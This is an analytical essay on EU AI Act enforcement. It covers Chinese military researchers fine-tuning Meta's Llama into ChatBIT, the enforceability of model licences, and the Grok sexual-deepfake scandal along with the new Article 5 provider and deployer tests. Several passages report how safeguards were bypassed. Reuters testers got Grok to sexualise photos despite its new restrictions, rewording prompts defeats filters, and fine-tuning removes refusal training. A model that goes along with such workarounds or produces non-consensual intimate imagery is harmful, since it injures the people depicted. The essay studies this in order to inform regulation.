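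The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to predict from, and a rehearing might not change the result.

Meanwhile, the government has not consistently treated Anthropic as a danger. In April Amodei held talks with senior White House officials about Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity capabilities, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

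## Meta's Llama and the Chinese military researchers

Meta often doesn't know who has its Llama models, because they are open-weight and anyone can download them. Anthropic at least knows that the Pentagon has Claude, though it can't see what the Pentagon does with it. Meta's terms banned military use from the start, yet in 2024 reporters found that researchers at Chinese military institutes had built an intelligence tool on Llama. It is just as hard for a developer to detect an employer or a welfare office that downloads its model.

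### What the researchers built

The tool, ChatBIT, answers questions on military subjects. Its six developers described it in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), published in a Chinese defence journal in June 2024. Two of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the others at two Beijing universities. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, that is, to train the existing model further on specialised examples.

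The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another model fine-tuned from LLaMA. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on four measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. That is a modest gain, and similar wording is weak evidence that an answer is correct. They hoped to use ChatBIT later for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions, but did not say whether anyone had deployed it.

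Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of word fragments that most models learn from. This understates what fine-tuning can do, because a model that can already read and write needs far less data than one trained from scratch.

Other Chinese papers described more uses of Llama. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that researchers at a state aviation company used Llama 2 to plan the jamming of enemy radar, and that their simulated results improved by 25–31%. Police researchers proposed using Llama to summarise incident reports and to search social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records. The policing use is the closest to an Article 5 ban, although deciding which incidents need a quick response differs from predicting who will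 commit a crime.

### How reporters found out

Pomfret and Pang, two Reuters reporters, broke the story on 1 November 2024 in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Their evidence came from the published papers and from analysts who had studied them, not from any monitoring by Meta. Meta might never have learned of ChatBIT if the researchers had not wanted academic credit. Published papers are unlikely to reveal a use such as a call-centre manager ranking staff by their mood, because the manager has no reason to write one.

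Pomfret and Pang identified ChatBIT's underlying model as Llama 2 and dated its release to February 2023. Meta released the first LLaMA that month and Llama 2 in July, and Zhang and colleagues name the first LLaMA in their abstract. The two models had different licences. The first model's licence, Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, allowed only non-commercial research and ruled out military purposes, biometric processing and surveillance, including research on surveillance. Llama 2's terms allowed most commercial use but also banned military use, so ChatBIT broke Meta's terms whichever model it used.

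### Meta's response

A Meta policy director told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The company said it took measures to prevent misuse, but it is not known to have acted against the researchers or their institutes. According to GZERO Media, Meta also dismissed the role of a single "outdated" version as irrelevant.

Days later, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was opening Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. One contractor, Scale AI, was fine-tuning Llama for tasks such as planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses. Clegg did not mention ChatBIT. He argued that American open models should become the world standard before Chinese ones did.

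Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, from 2025, still bans military uses and espionage, though Meta considers requests for exceptions case by case. An investigator who found someone using a Llama model to plan a military operation would therefore also need to know whether Meta had granted that user an exception.

### What is left after the download

Suppose the call centre's IT department downloads an open-weight model that understands speech and installs it on a server in the building. The team leader uploads the week's recordings and asks which agents sound demotivated. The developer has no account to suspend or log to search, and it cannot filter the questions or answers. The model may refuse, but anyone with the files and some skill can fine-tune it until it complies. If the developer releases a safer version, the old copy keeps working.

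Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company cannot see what people put into a downloaded model or get out of it, unless they send this to Meta or publish it. The developer still has the licence and may learn of some uses from published work, as Meta did with ChatBIT. A host such as Hugging Face can also remove a version of Llama advertised for scoring staff morale, which stops new downloads from that site but doesn't affect existing copies. Otherwise, someone has to notice the use in the application itself or through its effects on the agents.

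Many people who use open-weight models rent access from a hosting company, which can read requests and close accounts much as OpenAI can. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights in August 2026. Seven of the eight were Chinese. But a hosting company applies its own rules and may have little interest in the developer's, and a customer who dislikes the host's rules can leave, sometimes to run the model on their own computer. Alibaba says its Qwen3.8-27B can run on consumer hardware and, once compressed, on a laptop, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

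### How a licence is meant to restrict use

A use-restricting licence lets people copy and modify a model on condition that they avoid certain uses. Under the first LLaMA licence, clicking "I Accept" or using the software counted as agreement. Anyone who passed on the files, or something built from them, had to include a copy of the licence. Any breach ended the licence automatically. Meta could then sue for breach of contract, or for copyright infringement if the user went on copying the model.

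The most common obstacle to enforcement is proof, because Meta would have to show that a tool contains Llama and that someone used it for a banned purpose. The ChatBIT researchers documented both in a journal, but Meta could not see either if someone ran a renamed model on a private server, and the first LLaMA licence gave it no right to inspect a user's systems.

Jurisdiction would have been the main obstacle to enforcing Llama's licence in the ChatBIT case. Under the licence, disputes go to courts in San Mateo County, California. A Chinese military institute could claim immunity as part of a foreign state or simply ignore a judgment. Meta would also struggle to show a financial loss, since it gave the model away.

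It is also uncertain whether the terms bind someone who got the files from a third party. Meta at first gave LLaMA only to researchers it approved, but the files leaked onto file-sharing networks within about a week. A person who downloaded a leaked copy may never have seen the licence, and US courts generally want evidence that users had notice of the terms. If that person never agreed to the licence, Meta could not sue for breach of contract and would have to argue that copying the model without permission infringed its copyright. It is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights, because they are billions of numbers calculated by a computer rather than written by a person.

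Even a valid copyright might not cover every banned use. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, a 2010 case about a bot for the game World of Warcraft, a US appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the breach involves a right that copyright protects, such as copying. Fine-tuning produces a modified copy, so Meta could have argued that ChatBIT's developers infringed its copyright. That argument would be weaker against an officer who only typed questions into the finished tool.

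Cheung calls the restrictions "paper tigers". No developer appears to have sued anyone for using downloaded weights in a banned way. In March 2023, Meta used copyright notices to get GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove a tool for downloading the leaked LLaMA files. The notices concerned distribution, and people who already had the files kept them.

Commercial terms have had more effect. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese business article, reports that the American cloud company DigitalOcean confirmed a commercial deal with Moonshot that includes technical support and early access to the next model. Unlike someone who secretly misuses a free download, a cloud company advertises the models it sells, has money to pay and wants to stay on good terms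 with the developer.

### The licences of 2026

Most leading open-weight models now come from China, and their newer restrictions mainly protect the developer's income:

| Model | Licence | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | MIT | None on use |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Zhipu) | MIT | None on use |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Custom | Use must be lawful; companies that sell access to models need an agreement if group revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months |
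| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Custom | Companies that sell access to models or offer AI work assistants need a licence if group revenue exceeds $50 million in 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 | None on use |
| MiniMax M3 | Custom | A list of banned uses, including any military purpose; products with yearly revenue above $20 million need approval |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Apache 2.0 | None on use |

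MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard open-source licences that require little more than keeping the copyright and licence notices. MiniMax's licence is the closest to Meta's old approach. Besides military use, it bans producing illegal content, harming minors, spreading falsehoods to cause harm, and promoting discrimination. It does not mention social scoring, surveillance or emotion inference. Moonshot AI's licence has no list of banned uses, but it requires lawful use, so a customer who breaks Article 5 also breaks the licence. That may give Moonshot a claim against the customer, but it does not help a regulator find the customer.

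Meta has moved away from use bans. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes the model, released in August, as suitable for running locally to protect privacy. Muse Glimmer has an Apache licence, so a military institute could fine-tune it without breaking Meta's licence terms.

Developers have two reasons to drop such bans. Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* explains that a licence restricting what people may do with software does not meet the accepted definition of open source. Huxiu notes that restrictions also drive customers away when a similar model is available under the MIT licence. The same competition makes MiniMax's military ban easy to avoid, because anyone who objects can download DeepSeek's model instead.

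Some licences exclude whole regions. MiniMax's licence for its video model H3 excludes the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The company cited a copyright lawsuit for the American exclusion and regulatory uncertainty for the others. It says organisations in the other three can apply for a licence if they commit to safeguards that meet local law. This lets MiniMax question customers before granting permission, but not verify their answers afterwards.

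Regional limits can also leave gaps. Meta does not license Llama 4's image-reading models to companies based in the EU, but an American company may build a product on them and sell it there. An Irish call centre could therefore buy software that monitors its agents' faces without needing a licence from Meta, although Article 5 would still prohibit the use.

### The case for open weights

Mozilla, the non-profit group behind the Firefox browser, argues that open models let people own technology that no company would rent to them. It cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on phones with no signal. A company that runs its own model also keeps access to it if a provider changes its prices or rules. Mozilla promotes open technology, but these benefits don't depend on its neutrality.

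Privacy is probably the strongest argument here. A hospital can analyse patients' notes without sending them to a company that might read them while looking for misuse. But this privacy also prevents anyone outside the hospital from seeing a banned use.

Open weights also help investigators. If the town that ranked its grant applicants used a downloaded model and recorded the version, an investigator can test the same files, even after the developer has replaced that model with a newer one. If the town fine-tuned the model, she would also need the modified copy.

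Closing the models probably wouldn't have stopped the PLA from using them either. In *Artificial Eyes*, a report from the security firm Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judges it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry have used both open and proprietary models, including foreign ones, to develop intelligence tools.

### Enforcing bans against deployers

Supporters of open weights can reply that authorities should pursue whoever uses a model for a banned purpose, not whoever published it. Article 5 already allows this, because it binds deployers whichever model they choose. In some ways the call centre with its own server is easier to investigate, because the model, the recordings and any chat history are in one building, where Irish officers can copy them without asking a foreign provider for help.

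But if the team leader deletes the chats, nobody else has a copy. There may not even be a subscription invoice to show that the office uses AI. The authority would depend more heavily on an agent or IT worker to report the practice, and on inspectors who can recover deleted files.

Identifying which model someone is using also becomes harder. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian purchasing. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, find it unclear how the order applies to models that other companies have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's models or trained on their outputs. Article 5 avoids this problem because an inspector has to prove what the call centre did with the recordings, not which model it used.

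None of this would have worked against ChatBIT, since no European or American inspector can visit the Academy of Military Science. The developer's only real control over such a user is deciding whether to publish the weights. DeepSeek has now set conditions for publishing, including limits on releasing the weights of its most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China's government has not settled how to balance openness against control. But holding back only the strongest models would do little to prevent social scoring or workplace emotion inference. Ranking 200 grant applicants doesn't take an especially capable model, and people can keep using the models they have already downloaded.

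## Grok and the EU ban on sexual deepfakes

For most banned uses, the AI Act does not specify how far the provider of a general-purpose system must go to prevent them. However, the two bans added in 2026, on non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, include a test for the provider's safeguards. Legislators adopted these bans after users of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, made huge numbers of sexualised images of real people.

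### A misuse anyone could count

From late December 2025, X users replied to other people's photos asking Grok to alter them, for example by putting a woman in a bikini. Grok posted the results in the same public thread. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, recounts that users needed only a picture and a few words to get images of children undressed, in sexual positions and sometimes being physically hurt. On 7 January, Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, reported that Grok was still making sexualised images of prominent women and minors.

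Outsiders could estimate the scale because so much of this happened in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in 11 days. From that sample, it estimated that about 3 million of the images were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

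Vergnolle treats the 23,000 images as a minimum and describes all of them as child sexual abuse material. But the figure was extrapolated from about 100 images in the sample, so with sampling error alone, the true number could be between about 18,000 and 28,000. The campaign group also counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and many of those would not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

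xAI's own usage policy banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. Grok's pictures of children broke the second rule, but a woman edited into a bikini did not clearly break the first. xAI was also much better placed to notice than a provider looking for social scoring. It had the request, the original photo and the result, and its own chatbot had published the result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*, X blamed users for their prompts.

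### What the restrictions stopped

On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to make image requests in public replies. Free users could still use other routes, including Grok's separate app. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers, and that it would block such images where they are illegal.

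Reuters then had nine reporters upload fully clothed photos of themselves and colleagues and ask Grok for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 late that month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's model refused the same or nearly the same requests. The tests show that the new restrictions were easy to get past, though 98 requests are too few to establish how often Grok failed in ordinary use. X seems to have changed what Grok posted publicly more than what it would make for users in private.

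### Investigations in the EU and the UK

The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok. On 26 January it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The law professor Guido Noto La Diega, quoted in the University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes*, said regulators can order a platform such as X to change the feature or switch it off, and can impose large fines if it doesn't. In December 2026 Vergnolle still described the investigation as a critical test of the DSA.

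The Commission had already fined X €120 million under the same law at the end of 2025, partly because X had not given researchers access to public data. AlgorithmWatch asked several large platforms for data to trace how nudification tools spread. Apple and Google supplied it, but X refused, saying AlgorithmWatch had not shown that the research concerned a systemic risk. Outsiders could count Grok's public replies, but they would need X's cooperation to get much of the other data.

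Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. British law covered X as a place where users share images, but did not clearly cover a chatbot that makes an image for one person in private, so Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok app in the same way. To close that gap, the government is legislating against nudification tools and bringing AI chatbots within the scope of regulation, according to Digital Watch.

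### Did the EU need a new ban?

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or only needs to enforce its existing rules. For X, enforcement may well have been enough, since the DSA already gave the Commission power over the feature. But the DSA's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, and *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann et al., 2026), a brief from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, found that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites.

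The researchers had searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. Fifty members, 46 of them women, were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, but the researchers found live manipulated images of only eight. Others appeared on pages that placed their portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool, or only in old search results. Still, a law that mostly concerns removing images after someone has made them is hard to use against a page that invites visitors to undress a named politician.

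Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that there was "perceived to be a lacuna in the law". The Parliament approved the amending regulation in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

### Which images the bans cover

The first new ban, Article 5(1)(ba), covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* contain the legislators' explanation. Recital 12 lists the intimate parts, including exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. It excludes from the ban partially nude pictures that show none of these parts and no sexually explicit activity.

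The bikini edits that made Grok notorious would therefore usually fall outside the ban. Images of cartoonish or physically impossible bodies also fall outside it. A picture counts as realistic if the person looks credible, however absurd the setting, so a lifelike nude of a politician on the moon would be covered. Merely brightening an existing nude photo or changing its background does not break the ban, because the edit exposes no more of the body.

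The second ban, Article 5(1)(bb), covers child sexual abuse material as defined in a 2011 EU directive. It applies regardless of consent and even if the child isn't real. INHOPE, a network of hotlines that report such material, explains in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that current tools can produce it without starting from an existing photo. The ban makes an exception where national law recognises a legitimate reason, such as a police investigation. The recitals also mention testing a system for compliance, but a tester still needs a defence under national law.

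### The provider test, step by step

Paragraph 1a of Article 5, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets out only two situations in which a provider may not release a system that makes such material.

First, the article bans any system whose intended purpose is to make sexual deepfakes, even if the provider has added filters.

If the provider intended the system for something else, an authority has to assess whether the system's design, training, capabilities or user-facing functions make the banned output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. If so, the system is banned unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" measures that reliably prevent the output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and that correct any misuse the provider observes or hears about.

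After January 2026, no provider of an image tool can plausibly claim that it could not foresee requests to undress people. The meaning of "reproducible" will probably cause more argument. The word should exclude a result that nobody can obtain again, but image generators give varying results, and users can keep trying. If a filter stops 98% of attempts, someone who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one banned image, assuming each attempt is independent. If the filter stops 99.9%, the chance falls to about 5%. A regulator would therefore learn more from how often users succeed over many attempts than from the failure rate for a single request.

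The duty to correct misuse continues after release. A provider whose filters were good enough at release can break the ban later by ignoring reports that users have found a way around them. This duty is part of the law for the deepfake ban, while for social scoring and emotion inference the Commission has only suggested a comparable duty in its non-binding Guidelines.

### The deployer test

The test for deployers is simpler and narrower, since they break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material. An advertising agency that uses a badly filtered image model for a shampoo campaign does not break the ban, even if the model once produces a nude nobody asked for. But an employee there who rewords requests until the filter lets through a nude picture of a colleague does break it, however good the provider's safeguards are.

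Purpose is easier to prove for sexual deepfakes than for most other uses banned by Article 5, because it is usually clear from the request. A prompt to digitally undress a colleague shows its purpose much more clearly than a prompt to rank 200 people.

Stanciuc's claim that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose may be too broad. A teenager who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate at home might fall under the Act's exemption for private use. The Commission considers criminal activity to be outside that exemption, but whether making the picture is a crime depends on the country. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise making and then sharing such deepfakes, but it does not clearly cover someone who keeps the picture private. Member states should not punish the same conduct twice under criminal law and the AI Act, according to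 the recitals.

### The safeguards in recital 12

Recital 12 lists measures a provider could take but does not require any particular one. They vary a great deal in how well they survive once someone downloads the model:

| Safeguard | What the provider does | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Removes nude or abusive images from the training data | Remains until someone retrains the model on such images |
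| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline requests to undress people | Remains, but further training can undo it |
| Prompt and output controls | Checks the request, the finished picture or both | The user can usually remove them |
| Usage restrictions | Bans the use or limits functions such as photo editing | Licence terms remain, but technical limits may not |
| Abuse detection | Looks for accounts that keep trying | The provider can't see the attempts |
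| Notice and action | Accepts reports and acts on them | Can improve the next version, but not existing copies |

The recital suggests that providers that keep control of the system through a platform or web interface track and report misuse, in line with privacy law. Under the recital, the way a provider distributed an open-source system affects which corrections are reasonable.

Legislators also did not want to stop research, so the recital says the ban should not prevent providers from developing a system's technical ability to generate or manipulate images, including nude images that may be necessary for a medical simulation.

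### A dedicated nudification site

A site that advertises software for undressing anyone in a photo fails at the first step. *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* (Batista Cabanas, 2026) describes how these tools analyse the outline of a clothed person and generate a synthetic naked body in its place. They became popular in 2017 and now need only one photo to produce a convincing result.

An operator could try to pass the first part of the test by claiming that the site is only for images of people who have consented. Many sites ask the user to tick a box confirming this, but the box records only the uploader's claim, and the law requires the consent of the person in the picture. Under Recital 12, a system intended for intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that person's own consent. One way could be a live camera check that the user is the person in the photo.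 A site with only a tick box should fail the second part of the test even if it passes the first.

### A general chatbot with filters

Whether the ban covers a general image chatbot depends on its safeguards, because the chatbot is not designed to make nudes. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that companies such as OpenAI and Google block requests to show someone naked or in a sexual act, but that users can get around these blocks.

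A chatbot can still be legal if users sometimes get around its safeguards. According to recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. They must also take account of workarounds that need no significant technical modification. Rewording a prompt is one such workaround, so a provider whose filter is defeated by a well-known phrase could not dismiss this as misuse beyond its control.

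If this test had applied to Grok in January, xAI would have had a weak defence for any images that showed nudity. The edits were easy to request, users obtained them repeatedly, and competing chatbots refused the requests that Reuters tried. But the ban took effect only on 2 December, so an authority would have to test Grok as it works now. Köver writes that the ban applies to the part of a system that makes the prohibited content, which would let xAI disable photo editing and leave the rest of Grok running.

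A case against Grok would go to the AI Office, because xAI develops both the chatbot and its model and because Grok is built into X. Under Recital 32, the Commission may use evidence collected under the DSA in an AI Act case only if the company agrees, and vice versa. It may therefore have to ask for documents about Grok again, even if its staff already have copies.

### A downloadable image model

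The test is hardest to apply to a downloadable image model. Article 5 covers systems, and a file of model weights with no interface may not be one. If the developer releases it with working software, or another company builds a website on it, there is a system. The next part of the test is whether that system can make banned images "without requiring significant technical modification". A model that can undress people in images as soon as it is installed meets that condition, but one that first needs weeks of retraining probably does not.

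In a common case between these, a user downloads a small add-on file that someone else trained on pornography and loads it into the model. The add-on changes the model substantially, but loading it takes a few clicks and almost no skill. It is unclear from the article whether a change is "significant" because of its difficulty or its effect on the model.

According to Köver, AlgorithmWatch warned against holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse, because this would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. Köver explains that someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards becomes responsible for the modified system. That is fair, but it helps only if an authority can find the person. Shultz and colleagues wanted the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well.

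At least two nudification sites already send users' photos to a model that the sites label as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model family. The sites are the obvious enforcement targets because each sells a finished product for undressing people. Alibaba's responsibility, if any, depends on what Qwen does before anyone modifies it and what safeguards came with it.

### The first days of the ban

Agora and Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, checked the ten most visited nudification sites on the day the ban took effect. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026), a first-hand account, reports that nine were still accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the nine remained online that afternoon and that the only site apparently taken down was governed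 by Estonian law. One site is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that the ban works best on providers within reach of an EU authority.

The traffic analysis firm Similarweb estimates that the sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, about a sixth of them (6.3 million) from the EU. The figures count visits rather than people or pictures, and they predate the ban. They suggest that the sites could lose the EU market and keep most of their traffic, which limits the pressure a ban in one region can put on them.

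The investigators also tested ten sites with a photorealistic, AI-generated picture to avoid using a real person's photo. None rejected it because of its content. Eight started generating a nude version without payment, and six showed the result for free. An operator could argue that the result was legal because the picture showed no identifiable person. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators will need full insight into how the sites process photos, or a legal way to test them with real pictures donated for the purpose. For example, an officer could upload a consenting colleague's photo and see whether the site tries to contact the colleague.

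The Austrian Green party used the analysis to demand immediate enforcement (Grüne, 2026). Green members of the European Parliament had commissioned the analysis, according to NewsIreland.EU, but the test results are specific enough for others to check. The party also pointed out that Austria had not yet named a responsible authority. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, by contrast, has received more than 40 new staff positions for its work on the AI Act, according to Köver. It is early to call the ban a failure, though operators had known since July that it was coming.

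National authorities will be responsible for many of these sites, because the company that developed the site is unrelated to the one that developed the model behind it. Even heavy fines will have little effect on operators nobody can find. The EU's general market surveillance law lets authorities order the removal of online content, or have access to a site restricted, if a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works. Such orders would make the sites harder to reach from the EU without shutting them down.

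### The requests to Apple, Google and Meta

The European Commission began by requesting information from Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It asked how nudification apps might be spreading through their services, whether the companies had properly assessed the risk, and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. These requests fall under the DSA, so they do not yet enforce the new ban.

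The Commission says app stores are "often the main way" people reach these apps. An earlier Dutch study, Offlimits (2025), suggests search engines matter more. It examined ten nudification websites and found no apps in Apple's or Google's stores aimed specifically at making nudes, but a Google search immediately returned pages that listed and promoted such sites. Both may be right, because an app sold as an ordinary photo editor can also undress people. But for the ten sites in the December analysis, search results and advertising are probably more important than app stores. Mantzarlis found an advertisement on Meta for the platform behind one of them, and the sites still relied on companies such as Cloudflare and Google to operate.

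Shultz and colleagues want due-diligence duties for app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars. This would spread enforcement across businesses that have offices and assets in the EU. But a host or payment company sees even less of the pictures than the site does, so it would have to act on names, complaints and lists from regulators.

Victims can act in the meantime. The Commission says that people and organisations can complain to the authorities or enforce the bans directly in court, and it has opened a complaint tool for systems supervised by the AI Office. A victim would still need to know which site made the picture, and the picture itself may not show that.

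### Is the standard too vague?

The article requires a provider's safeguards to be "reasonable", "adequate" and reliable, but it doesn't specify how many failures are too many. This is a problem for small companies, even though the Act caps their fines at the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover. The Commission's draft guidelines on the new bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027, more than a month after the bans began to apply.

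Under Recital 12, whether safeguards are adequate depends on current practice and demonstrated results, so a provider can compare its filters with those of its competitors and keep records of its own tests. According to Recital 14, the bans are proportionate because the ban on intimate material covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and because providers of systems with other purposes need only take reasonable measures. A fixed limit on the failure rate would be clearer, but a company could choose test prompts that it knows its filter can handle, and the limit would soon be out of date.

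The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while recital 12 also accepts those that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A court may have to resolve this inconsistency, since the recital is easier to satisfy but only the article is binding. The comparison with current practice could also set a low standard if every leading chatbot is easy to trick. The recital partly addresses this by requiring demonstrated results as well as up-to-date methods.

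### Could the same test work for scoring and emotions?

The deepfake test works because a filter can recognise most of what makes an image illegal from the image itself. It can detect nudity and realism, and often whether the request started from a photo of a real person. It can't detect consent, but a general chatbot can avoid needing to by refusing all realistic nudes of identifiable people, with fairly little loss to lawful users.

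If the same test were applied to social scoring, an authority would easily find that a chatbot's ability to rank people is foreseeable and reproducible. The provider would then need safeguards that reliably prevent banned rankings. Since the provider can't tell banned rankings from lawful ones by their text, it could comply only by making the chatbot refuse to rank people at all. This would also stop teachers, charities and lenders from using the chatbot for lawful work.

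Emotion inference is an intermediate case, because a provider can recognise a request to judge someone's mood from a recording but can't tell whether the ban applies to it. Refusing every such request from business customers would also block the call centre's lawful analysis of angry callers. Legislators might accept that loss, since Microsoft voluntarily removed emotion recognition from its face analysis service.

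The deployer test would be a poor one to copy. The current ban on social scoring depends on how a score affects people, not on whether anyone intended it as social scoring. If an authority also had to prove a banned purpose, the official who ranked the grant applicants could defend herself by saying she only wanted to save time.

The duty to correct reported misuse would transfer much better, because it does not require a filter to recognise a banned score in advance. If a worker reported that her employer was using a chatbot to find demotivated staff, the provider would have to investigate that account and deal with what it found. A regulator could check that the provider had done so by asking for the report and the provider's response, without reading millions of other conversations.
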